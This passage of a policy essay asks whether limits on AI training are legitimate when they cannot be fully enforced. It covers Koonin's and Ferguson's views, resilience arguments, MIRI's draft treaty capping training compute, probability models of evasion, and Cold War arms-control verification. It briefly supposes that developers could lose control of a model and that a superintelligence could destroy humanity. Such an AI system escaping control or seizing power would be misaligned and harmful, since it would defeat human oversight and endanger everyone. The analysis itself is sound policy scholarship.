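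Yet whether a country gains by cheating depends on how much it has to slow down to hide its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open country is 12 months ahead and the limit halves its speed. If the closed country carries on at full speed, it catches up in two years. If hiding cuts its speed to 60 percent, it needs ten years. If hiding cuts its speed to less than half, the open country's lead grows, even if inspectors never catch anyone. So the argument works only if a country can hide its work without slowing down too much, and Koonin gives no figures for the slowdown.

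The argument also assumes that the main danger is the wrong country taking the lead. If the danger is instead that any developer might lose control of a model, an open country may reduce it by slowing its own work, even if the closed country continues.

Niall Ferguson, a historian who also works at Hoover, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) wants the two countries to negotiate AI arms control and use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. He recalls that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up with the United States. But he argues that China has reason to talk now because it is behind and fears that the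 Americans will use their lead against it.

If Ferguson is right, national self-interest could produce an agreement as well as wreck one. But a country that signs because it is behind also has a motive to cheat until it catches up, and he says little about how either side would check on the other. He also calls for a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, but that would leave the companies free to keep training them.

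### Is there really nothing to inspect?

Much of Koonin's case depends on his claim about footprints. He is right that training has no *unique* footprint in satellite images. But he overstates the claim in his conclusion, where he writes that there is "no facility to inspect at the international level". That is wrong, because satellites can reliably detect data centers of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Ferguson's list of constraints on the AI race includes chip factories, lithography machines and electricity, all of which are physical and hard to conceal.

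Koonin's example of a training run that nobody could recognize is one for a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on as many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B would take about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or around ten weeks on 1,000 H100s. A facility of that size might well go unnoticed in satellite images. But the run would be below both the European and the American thresholds, so only a much lower limit, such as the proposed treaty's cap, would forbid it. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a year and a half. Koonin's remark that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" may be true of capable models but is not true of frontier ones, and he switches between the two without saying so.

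Other researchers think inspectors could verify much of what AI developers do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Martin and Kelly (2026) contradict Koonin most directly, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. But audits usually require access, and Koonin doubts that closed states would grant it.

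AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, supports Koonin by raising different difficulties. A chemical weapons inspector can look for sarin, which has no civilian use, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. It also notes that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, a fraction of what AI companies pay senior engineers. A compute cap avoids the first problem, since the inspector needs to know only how large a training run is, but it doesn't close the pay gap.

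Koonin says that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded nuclear inspectors for a time, but he still calls the inspection regime "not nothing". So he does not hold the full-enforcement view, even about what makes a rule effective. He thinks inspectors would catch too few AI breaches to matter. Whether he is right depends heavily on where the threshold is.

### What Koonin recommends instead

Koonin ends with six recommendations. He wants policymakers to admit what they cannot control, because promising full control gives people an "illusion of safety". He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body read them in confidence. He wants governments to invest in defenses, such as protecting critical infrastructure and the files that contain trained models. He thinks the United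 States should try to stay at the frontier, because he would rather have developers at the frontier who answer to courts and voters. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks and could make future models easier to oversee.

Koonin's remaining recommendation is for narrow international agreements on the worst applications, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons or attacks on nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of verification. If outsiders can't tell whether a state is training a dangerous system or a commercial one, inspectors will struggle to find a model that designs pathogens. A cap on the size of training runs looks easier to check. The advantage of the narrow agreements is that states would lose little by keeping them. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad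 Amir (2026) relies entirely on this advantage, recommending rules that would benefit each state whatever its rivals did, such as requiring a human to authorize any use of lethal force.

### Can a rule bind only the people within reach?

The proposal to require records depends on a government's power over developers in its own territory. Koonin rejects approval before release, but he sees merit in examiners who could require a developer to fix problems, as bank supervisors do. A government with that power could presumably also make a developer stop a training run, so his objection to a domestic limit must be mainly about what it would achieve. He says domestic oversight can make developers within a jurisdiction accountable but "cannot constrain global AI development", and he warns that an AI lab, unlike a bank, could move abroad.

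Both points may be correct, but neither concerns evasion, since an American limit would not bind a foreign developer or one that had really moved its work abroad. Countries ban child labor even though factories elsewhere use it, and few people think the ban is legitimate only if the whole world complies. AI is a harder case because a foreign model can harm people at home, so a domestic limit protects them less, though it can still protect them from domestic developers. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, goes further, arguing that American states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

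Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying such rules to companies instead of models. Their example is a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think training compute is a poor guide to danger. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for the California bill then under discussion to cover it. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, so legislators would not have to revise a spending threshold as often.

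Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to evade the threshold, but think this would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and courts already know how to look past corporate structures. They worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to this. They also leave open what the companies would have to do. The duties could range from disclosure to the licenses and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, so the proposal would limit training only if legislators chose the heavier duties.

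Ferguson is more pessimistic about domestic enforcement. He thinks a regulator would be as unable to restrain the leading AI companies as the FBI was to restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. But he also mentions the trials that broke up the Mafia's governing commission in the 1980s. The laws against murder and extortion were still legitimate in the decades between.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

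In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop the case for investing in defenses much further than Koonin does. They contrast resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, with nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one barrier. If someone leaks a model or a hostile state trains its own, a society that relied on that barrier has little other protection.

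Defenses against the harm itself work no matter who built the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, give the example of the early internet, where worms spread between computers and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies wrote safer software, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them, and nobody responded by restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

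A government can both build defenses and limit training, and the limit might give it more time to build them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for some mild restrictions, but they think nonproliferation gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the frontier. They disagree with Ferguson about how much those months matter. They think tools that find software flaws have historically helped defenders more than attackers. Ferguson cites the opposite argument, that attackers have the advantage, at least until defenders catch up, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must find and fix them all.

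Resilience will be incomplete as well. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies already struggle to defend their computers, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at organizing this sort of work. Their case also depends on AI remaining controllable. In the earlier essay, they acknowledge that nonproliferation might be necessary against a superintelligence, and that wide access to AI could make such a system harder to contain.

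### From futility to legitimacy

Koonin judges a policy by its effectiveness. He objects that limits on AI training would waste resources, burden those who comply and help rivals, but he never says that a government has no right to impose them. Amir, who also thinks a pause is unachievable, says explicitly that its flaw is "not moral but political".

A critic has to add a moral premise to conclude that a limit is illegitimate, such as that a government wrongs people by imposing useless rules. Together with Koonin's predictions, that premise would make a limit illegitimate if it achieved nothing, but not if it slowed dangerous development somewhat. Another possible premise, which is harder to deny, is that a government must not leave its citizens more exposed to a hostile power. This would make the argument about open and closed countries decisive if the facts supported it, which would depend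 on how much hiding hinders development.

On legitimacy, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They give licenses for AI development as an example of a policy that restricts freedom, and experts do disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic. This principle does not depend on evasion, since it could rule out a license that every developer obeyed. It is also difficult to apply here, because the belief that frontier training is safe enough to leave alone is controversial too, and people who reject it have to live with the risk anyway. A defender of the principle could reply that the state must justify restricting people but need not justify leaving them alone, though that reply is weaker when the activity may endanger others.

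Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay has a more flexible standard. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts against harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A training limit that a legislature passed after open debate would be precautionary, but it would not bypass democratic procedures. Whether it burdened people who are not directly responsible would depend on the danger. A developer does not commit the cyberattack when a criminal misuses its model, but it is directly responsible if it loses control of a model during training. Evasion matters indirectly because it makes a limit less effective, and the burdens of a less effective limit are harder to justify when a less restrictive policy might do as well.

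Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that enforcement tends to escalate. As training gets cheaper and open-weight models spread, a government determined to prevent all access to dangerous capabilities would need to control which models anyone may release, and might eventually want to restrict where researchers can work. This is awkward for the full-enforcement view, which holds that a government may limit training only when it can stop nearly every breach. Under that view, a government has to acquire sweeping powers over people who have done nothing wrong before it may restrain the few developers that worry it. Those powers could be much harder to justify than the limit itself, and a government that tolerates some evasion may not need them.

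## A proposed treaty that needs near-complete enforcement

The nonprofit MIRI's draft treaty, whose low cap was mentioned earlier, would give governments many of the powers that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which the treaty defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds one with present methods. Its May 2026 summary keeps the original thresholds, and the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the claim that the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today.

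### What the agreement would forbid

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to a new international agency. The developer would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, who would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. The agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the agency could exempt safe projects, such as medical ones, even above the cap.

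People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are open-weight, so nobody can recall them. But the draft forbids anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The drafters set the main cap below the frontier of the time (DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. They don't expect models under the cap to be dangerous with mid-2025 algorithms.

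Governments would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a facility that inspectors monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A developer with only 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so staying under the chip limit would make it hard to break the training limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger group, although, according to an appendix to the same document, the smallest ones would probably take until the second year. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. If they could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

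The draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because such advances would undermine the cap. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 FLOP what now takes 10^24, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. If the agency banned a line of research outright, governments could not fund it, and nobody could publish or teach it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

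A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centers.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. In the path they sketch, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips. They then exchange confidential reports each year and warn each other before large training runs. After that they negotiate training limits and test ways of checking them, but no limit applies until the full agreement takes effect. A gradual approach lets each government see how the other behaves before it gives up much, but it also leaves time to cheat. Scher and colleagues think there are probably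 no large secret state facilities yet and worry that there may be later. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, Scher cited past arms control to show that such rules have precedents, but warned that this one would not be easy.

The drafters acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would lose its lead in AI, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse. The drafters accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

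### One success or many

The drafters explain in a note that the treaty is so strict because a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty still did some good, because each extra nuclear state adds to the danger without ending the world. The drafters think a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war.

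A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine ten developers who intend to break the limit, each with a 5 percent chance of succeeding unseen, whatever happens to the others. All the figures here are invented. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

So if a single success would be a disaster, inspectors who stop 95 percent of attempts still leave a 40 percent chance of one. To bring that below 1 percent, they would have to let through only about one attempt in a thousand, instead of one in twenty.

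The same inspectors are far more effective if the harm grows with each breach, as it does with unpaid taxes. All ten developers succeed without enforcement, but the inspectors reduce the expected number of successes to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, preventing 95 percent of the expected harm. Making them fifty times stricter could prevent only the remaining 5 percent, which might not justify the money or the intrusion.

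If the ten developers in the first case try again every year with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 92 percent. To keep the risk below 1 percent over twenty years, each attempt could have no more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding, and it is hard to imagine inspectors reliable enough to achieve that.

These results assume that the attempts are independent, but they may not be. Suppose inspectors rely on a method with a hidden flaw that gives it a 5 percent chance of missing every developer and a 95 percent chance of catching them all. Each developer still has a 5 percent chance of success, and the expected number of successes is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one success falls from 40 percent to 5 percent. Independence is close to the worst case, because the chance that at least one of the ten developers succeeds can't exceed 50 percent,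 however their attempts are related. Shared failures also require a different remedy. More inspectors at large data centers won't help if the flaw is a new algorithm that makes small groups of chips dangerous.

The assumption of independence also leaves out how developers influence each other. The drafters fear that if one country withdrew to race for superintelligence, others might follow, and discovering that someone had cheated successfully could have the same effect. But developers who expect to fail may never try, so better enforcement can reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

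The calculation depends on an even bigger assumption, that every hidden breach leads to disaster. If the drafters are right about where danger starts, a developer who secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP has broken the cap but probably has not built anything dangerous. If only one hidden breach in twenty led to disaster, the chance of disaster in the first example would be about 2.5 percent instead of 40. A low cap can therefore make up for imperfect enforcement, as long as algorithms do not improve so much that small training runs become dangerous.

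Even a 40 percent risk would be an improvement for someone who thinks, as MIRI does, that the present course probably ends in catastrophe. The drafters admit that they cannot easily predict how well their measures would work, and in the preamble they promise only to reduce the chance of extinction. They want near-complete enforcement because a failure would do so much harm. They never argue that governments would lose the right to impose the limit if someone evaded it, so they do not hold the full-enforcement view. But trying to catch everyone could make the agreement harder to justify, since it involves surveillance, restrictions on research, and possibly the use of force.

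### Surveillance and forbidden research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same reasoning much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. In any large population a few people would use one, so cities would still be destroyed even if the police stopped most of them. Bostrom concludes that a civilization facing such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to anything suspicious.

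Bostrom thought his hypothesis gave governments a reason to develop such capacities, to be weighed against other reasons, including the danger that a despotic government would use them. He was not calling for anyone to build this system. Still, his example shows that a demand for near-perfect enforcement can lead to such a system when there are very many possible offenders.

Scher and colleagues are trying to keep that number small. Frontier training still takes thousands of chips and rare skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. These measures would be intrusive for the researchers but would fall far short of monitoring everyone with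 cameras.

The group could grow, however. The drafters put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 and think millions of people know the basics. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable. They therefore present the research ban partly as a way to avoid mass surveillance, since governments would restrict what thousands of specialists may study and leave everyone else's computers alone.

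This is a serious argument, but it depends on the research ban working. The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI and would be difficult to detect. If such a group succeeded, supporters of the agreement would have to choose between monitoring everyone and accepting the danger, which is the choice the ban was supposed to avoid.

The research ban also limits what people may find out and tell each other, whereas a cap limits only what they may do with expensive machines. The drafters call such restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some facts about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment anyone discovers them. They note that the Supreme Court never decided whether this was constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might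 have tested it. They also think penalties may need to be severe.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose anticipated many of these difficulties in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Belrose argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave out some countries and would not cover hardware. Work would move to secret laboratories and to countries with weaker rules, where the people doing it would be less careful. Chips would also keep improving during the pause. On the trend Belrose cited, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. Belrose also thought a worldwide pause would need global institutions so powerful that they could lead to permanent tyranny.

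Part of this objection is out of date. Belrose feared that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to study, but a pause today would leave them with far stronger models. The MIRI draft deals with two of the other points, because it aims to cover every country and restricts chip research. But this extends control to more places and activities, which makes the worry about tyranny more pressing. Although Belrose was predicting a consequence rather than disputing governments' right to act, the prediction still bears on legitimacy because, under most theories of authority, a tyranny has no right to rule.

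Scher and colleagues reply that tyranny is more likely without an agreement. They think that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. To guard against abuse of the agreement, they would share control among several countries, define its powers narrowly and make public how those powers are used. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

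That last point shows only that governments can acquire such powers, which nobody doubts. The argument about concentrated power is better, but it applies only if developers learn to control a superintelligence, and the drafters think developers are not on course to do so. The drafters worry most about an outcome in which no human is in charge. Their case therefore rests mainly on the claim that people should accept some risk of tyranny to avoid a larger risk of extinction. Whether people should do so depends on how likely each outcome is, and experts disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction.

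### Acting on doubtful evidence

Under the draft, members may take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying facilities. The draft defines twenty terms but not "credible evidence". If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, members are to assume that it is aiming at superintelligence, so an accuser needs evidence that a large run is taking place but does not have to show its purpose.

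Acting on weak evidence makes sense if missing an illegal training run would cause irreversible harm and a false alarm would only shut down a data center for a week. But when violations are rare, most of the accused will be innocent. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 suspicious sites, ten of which hide illegal runs, and their test detects 95 percent of the illegal runs but wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent sites. They will flag nine or ten guilty sites and about fifty innocent ones, so roughly five out of six accusations will be false. Owners can tolerate that error rate if an accusation leads to further inspection, but not if it leads to an airstrike.

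The draft treaty puts several steps between an accusation and the use of force. When one member accuses another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The governing council can order an inspection, and the host country must then give access within 24 hours. Members may use force only as a last resort, and only if it is necessary and proportionate. The attacker must state publicly what it is attacking and why, and must stop once the threat is over.

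However, members may skip the earlier measures, such as sanctions, in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a breach can happen quickly. On the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so a country that threw out its inspectors could break the cap days before its explanation was due. Training a frontier model would take longer, about two months on the same chips for a run the size of Grok 4's. Almost any breach of the cap at a large site could count as an emergency, so the exception would be easier to defend if it depended on how close a run was to being dangerous.

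Another problem is that the council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a ruling that its own attack had been unjustified. The draft does not require a member to recuse itself when the council judges its conduct. The drafters expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services, which would help them check on each other but would give smaller states little protection.

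An earlier, more inclusive version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence. It gave every member state a vote in a general conference, and a fifteen-seat council decided most questions by majority. The later version allows faster decisions and reflects the fact that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. But it also lets those two amend the agreement without a vote from any other member. A state that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice, and would have to surrender its larger groups of AI chips or let inspectors disable them. It would be hard to claim that such a state had consented to the amendment.

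### Force against states that never joined

Under international law, a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, but the drafters want this one to reach everyone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the plan as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Self-defense justifies force against outsiders better than the treaty's authority does, because people can defend themselves against someone without having authority over them. A homeowner may stop a neighbor from lighting a fire that would burn down the street, even if the neighbor never agreed to a fire code. Ladenson's view that coercion can be justified without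 any duty to obey fits this case. A state's refusal to sign therefore does not settle whether others may stop it.

A claim of self-defense needs stronger facts than ordinary law enforcement. The police may stop someone for driving at 60 where the limit is 55 without showing that he would have hit anyone, but a person who uses force in self-defense has to point to an actual danger. The rule presuming that every large unauthorized run aims at superintelligence works like a speed limit. Members can agree to treat each other that way, but their agreement can't make an outsider's training run dangerous. Bombing a country that never joined, for training a model slightly above the cap, would be very hard to defend when the drafters put the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous. The case for force gets stronger as a run approaches or passes the frontier, and as evidence of its developers'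 intentions grows.

International law is a further obstacle. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept strikes against a more distant danger, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The draft appeals to the right of self-defense and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require earlier action. Its precedents include the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These strikes show that states sometimes attack to stop a dangerous technology, but they don't establish a legal right to do so. The drafters of the earlier version, which has almost the same text on force, acknowledged that they were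 not well versed in international law.

MIRI argues that the agreement would make war less likely. States that understood the danger might attack a rival's data centers even without the agreement, and the agreement would give them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. This is plausible, but so is the possibility that the agreement would make attacks more common, since members promise not to retaliate for a "measured" attack, which makes attacking less risky. Nobody has tried such an arrangement with AI, so there is little evidence about which effect would be larger.

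The drafters hope that force will rarely be necessary because most states will want to join. Only members could keep using AI chips, and they would do so under supervision. Governments often use such economic pressure, and it does not invalidate a treaty. But international law treats a treaty as void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. If the threatened airstrikes are unlawful, a country that joined to avoid them might not be bound.

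Prosecution would be a less violent way to reach people in states that don't join the treaty. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) urges anyone designing enforcement to study the International Criminal Court, though not as a model of best practice. The court tries individuals, and can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. In a footnote, the MIRI drafters raise the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build a superintelligence. Prosecutors would have to prove their case, and a trial would not kill bystanders near a data center. But unless prosecution deterred people or caught them early, it would come too late to prevent the harm the drafters fear.

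### Is a total stop easier to enforce?

Some supporters of a halt argued in 2026 that governments would find it easier to end AI training and dismantle the industry that makes AI chips than to regulate AI. If an agreement allows some kinds of computing, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and governments have to keep agreeing on where the line is. The permitted chips also remain available to anyone who cheats. A country could leave the agreement and start training the same day. If the chips and factories no longer existed, it would first have to rebuild them, which would give other countries years to negotiate.

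The MIRI draft takes a middle course, stopping large training runs but letting people run existing models on monitored chips. Its drafters agree that a country without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to recover. They keep the chips because existing models are useful and they think inspectors can check how owners use the chips. Yet MIRI concedes that indirect methods of monitoring chips are difficult to make cheat-proof, which is a point in favor of the total stop.

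The argument for a total stop over finer regulation deliberately leaves out how hard it would be to get governments to adopt either policy, so it does not establish that a total stop is better. Someone could accept that finer regulation would allow more breaches and still prefer it because it would keep more of AI's benefits. That position is reasonable if each breach does limited harm, but weak if one breach could end civilization. Even if governments dismantled the industry, they would still have to find millions of existing chips, and any that owners hid would become more valuable.

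A total ban would be fairer in some ways, because officials would have fewer chances to favor one company over another and inspectors would not need to read anyone's code or data. But it would take existing models away from everyone who uses them harmlessly. Ease of enforcement can justify that only if a narrower rule would fail. If inspectors can reliably tell running a model from training one, a total ban imposes a large loss for little extra safety. If they cannot, training might continue under the narrower rule while people believed it had stopped.

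## How arms control settled for less than perfect verification

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, although each suspected the other would cheat if it could and neither could see everything the other did. The US Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could achieve. They asked instead whether verification was "adequate", and graded their confidence in it from high to very low.

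### The adequate standard and SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers but gave neither the right to send inspectors, so both would have to rely on satellites, radar and listening posts. Carter's officials called verification adequate if the United States would detect, in time to respond effectively, any cheating that posed a significant military risk, but they did not promise to catch every breach.

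Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that the Soviets faced a "double bind". Cheating on a scale small enough to stay hidden would gain them too little to justify the political risk, and if they cheated enough to matter, the Americans would see it in time to act. This reasoning depended on the size of the arsenals, because a few dozen extra missiles change little when each side already has thousands of warheads.

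Whether verification was good enough also depended on timing. The Iranian revolution had just closed two American posts that monitored Soviet missile tests, and Brown estimated that replacing them would take about a year. But The New York Times reported in April 1979 that he thought the gap would not be decisive, because the Soviets would need several years to complete a project that might violate the treaty.

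Two Ohio State University researchers made a similar numerical argument in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). To deploy a new missile in secret, the Soviets would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the Americans had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the chance that they would miss all four was 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which favors the Americans, because a country that can hide its tests may well be good at hiding its factories. If hiding one stage guaranteed hiding the rest, the chance of missing all four would be 50 percent. Still, a major weapons program took at least ten years, which gave the Americans a long time to notice something.

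Many Americans wanted more than this. *Verification*, a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a "legalistic" school that objected to every breach, even a militarily trivial one, because a government that overlooks small breaches may lose credibility when it protests against large ones. A "metaphysical" school wanted proof that the Soviets were not cheating at all. Its favorite saying was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass pointed out that this is true by definition, so no amount of inspection could refute it.

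The metaphysical school came close to demanding full enforcement as a condition for signing a treaty. Its members thought the United States would be foolish to rely on Soviet promises, which is different from thinking that a treaty with undetected violators does not bind the states that accepted it. One senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he was "adequately faithful". Brown answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered", which in arms control was usually no limit at all.

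After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside, and it never voted on the treaty. Both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986 even though neither had ratified it.

### Effective verification and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan's officials thought "adequate" verification was too lax. They believed the Soviets broke some rules even when doing so gave them no military advantage, and that ignoring these violations harmed the United States politically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, their new standard of "effective" verification meant detecting these violations as well as dangerous ones.

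The first big test was the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. It allowed inspectors onto each country's territory and let each side keep a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile plants. But the negotiator Paul Nitze, defending the treaty before the Senate in 1988, claimed only "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed. The Congressional Research Service observes that the "adequate" and "effective" standards looked much alike once officials had to defend an actual treaty.

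Under either standard, officials have to answer four questions about a possible breach:

1. Is it large enough to matter?
2. How long would it take to detect?
3. How long would an effective response take after that?
4. How long would the violator need to benefit from it?

Verification is good enough for a breach that matters if

detection time + response time < time until the violator benefits

A government that meets this condition can deny the violator its benefit, even though it failed to prevent the breach.

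The first question is partly political. Krass discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Verification would count as adequate if it could probably detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That rate, one percent of the stockpile a year, was enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown thought a president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of *The New York Times*.

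Governments can also detect a violation and fail to respond effectively. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew from the treaty while Russia kept the missile. Better satellites would not have helped, because the United States had already detected the violation. Many analysts had warned in the 1970s and 1980s that the United States might detect violations and then lack the means or the will to respond.

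### The Senate and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Seismographs can detect large underground explosions reliably but may miss very small ones. The US Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, 1999. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, and the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 48 votes in favor, 51 against and one senator answering "present".

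Shortly before the vote, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, according to an account at the time from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Witnesses who supported the treaty conceded this limit but argued, according to the Arms Control Association, that tests too small to detect had no military significance. A former defense secretary challenged their case. The two sides mostly agreed about what the instruments could detect but disagreed about which breaches mattered.

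Verification probably did not decide the Senate's 1999 vote on the nuclear test ban treaty. Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire said the day before the vote that the United States could not verify what other countries were doing (Congressional Record, 1999). But he called the "linchpin" whether American weapons would stay reliable if nobody could ever test them again. That worry would have remained even if every other country had complied perfectly. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, put more weight on the supporters' political miscalculations and on partisan divisions. Kimball favored the treaty, so he had a reason to play down the substantive objections, but the vote did follow party lines closely.

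Weak verification did not make the test ban illegitimate. Smith and his allies thought the treaty was bad for the United States, but they did not deny that governments may ban nuclear tests. The treaty did not bind the United States because the Senate refused consent, and a refusal would have had the same effect even with flawless monitoring.

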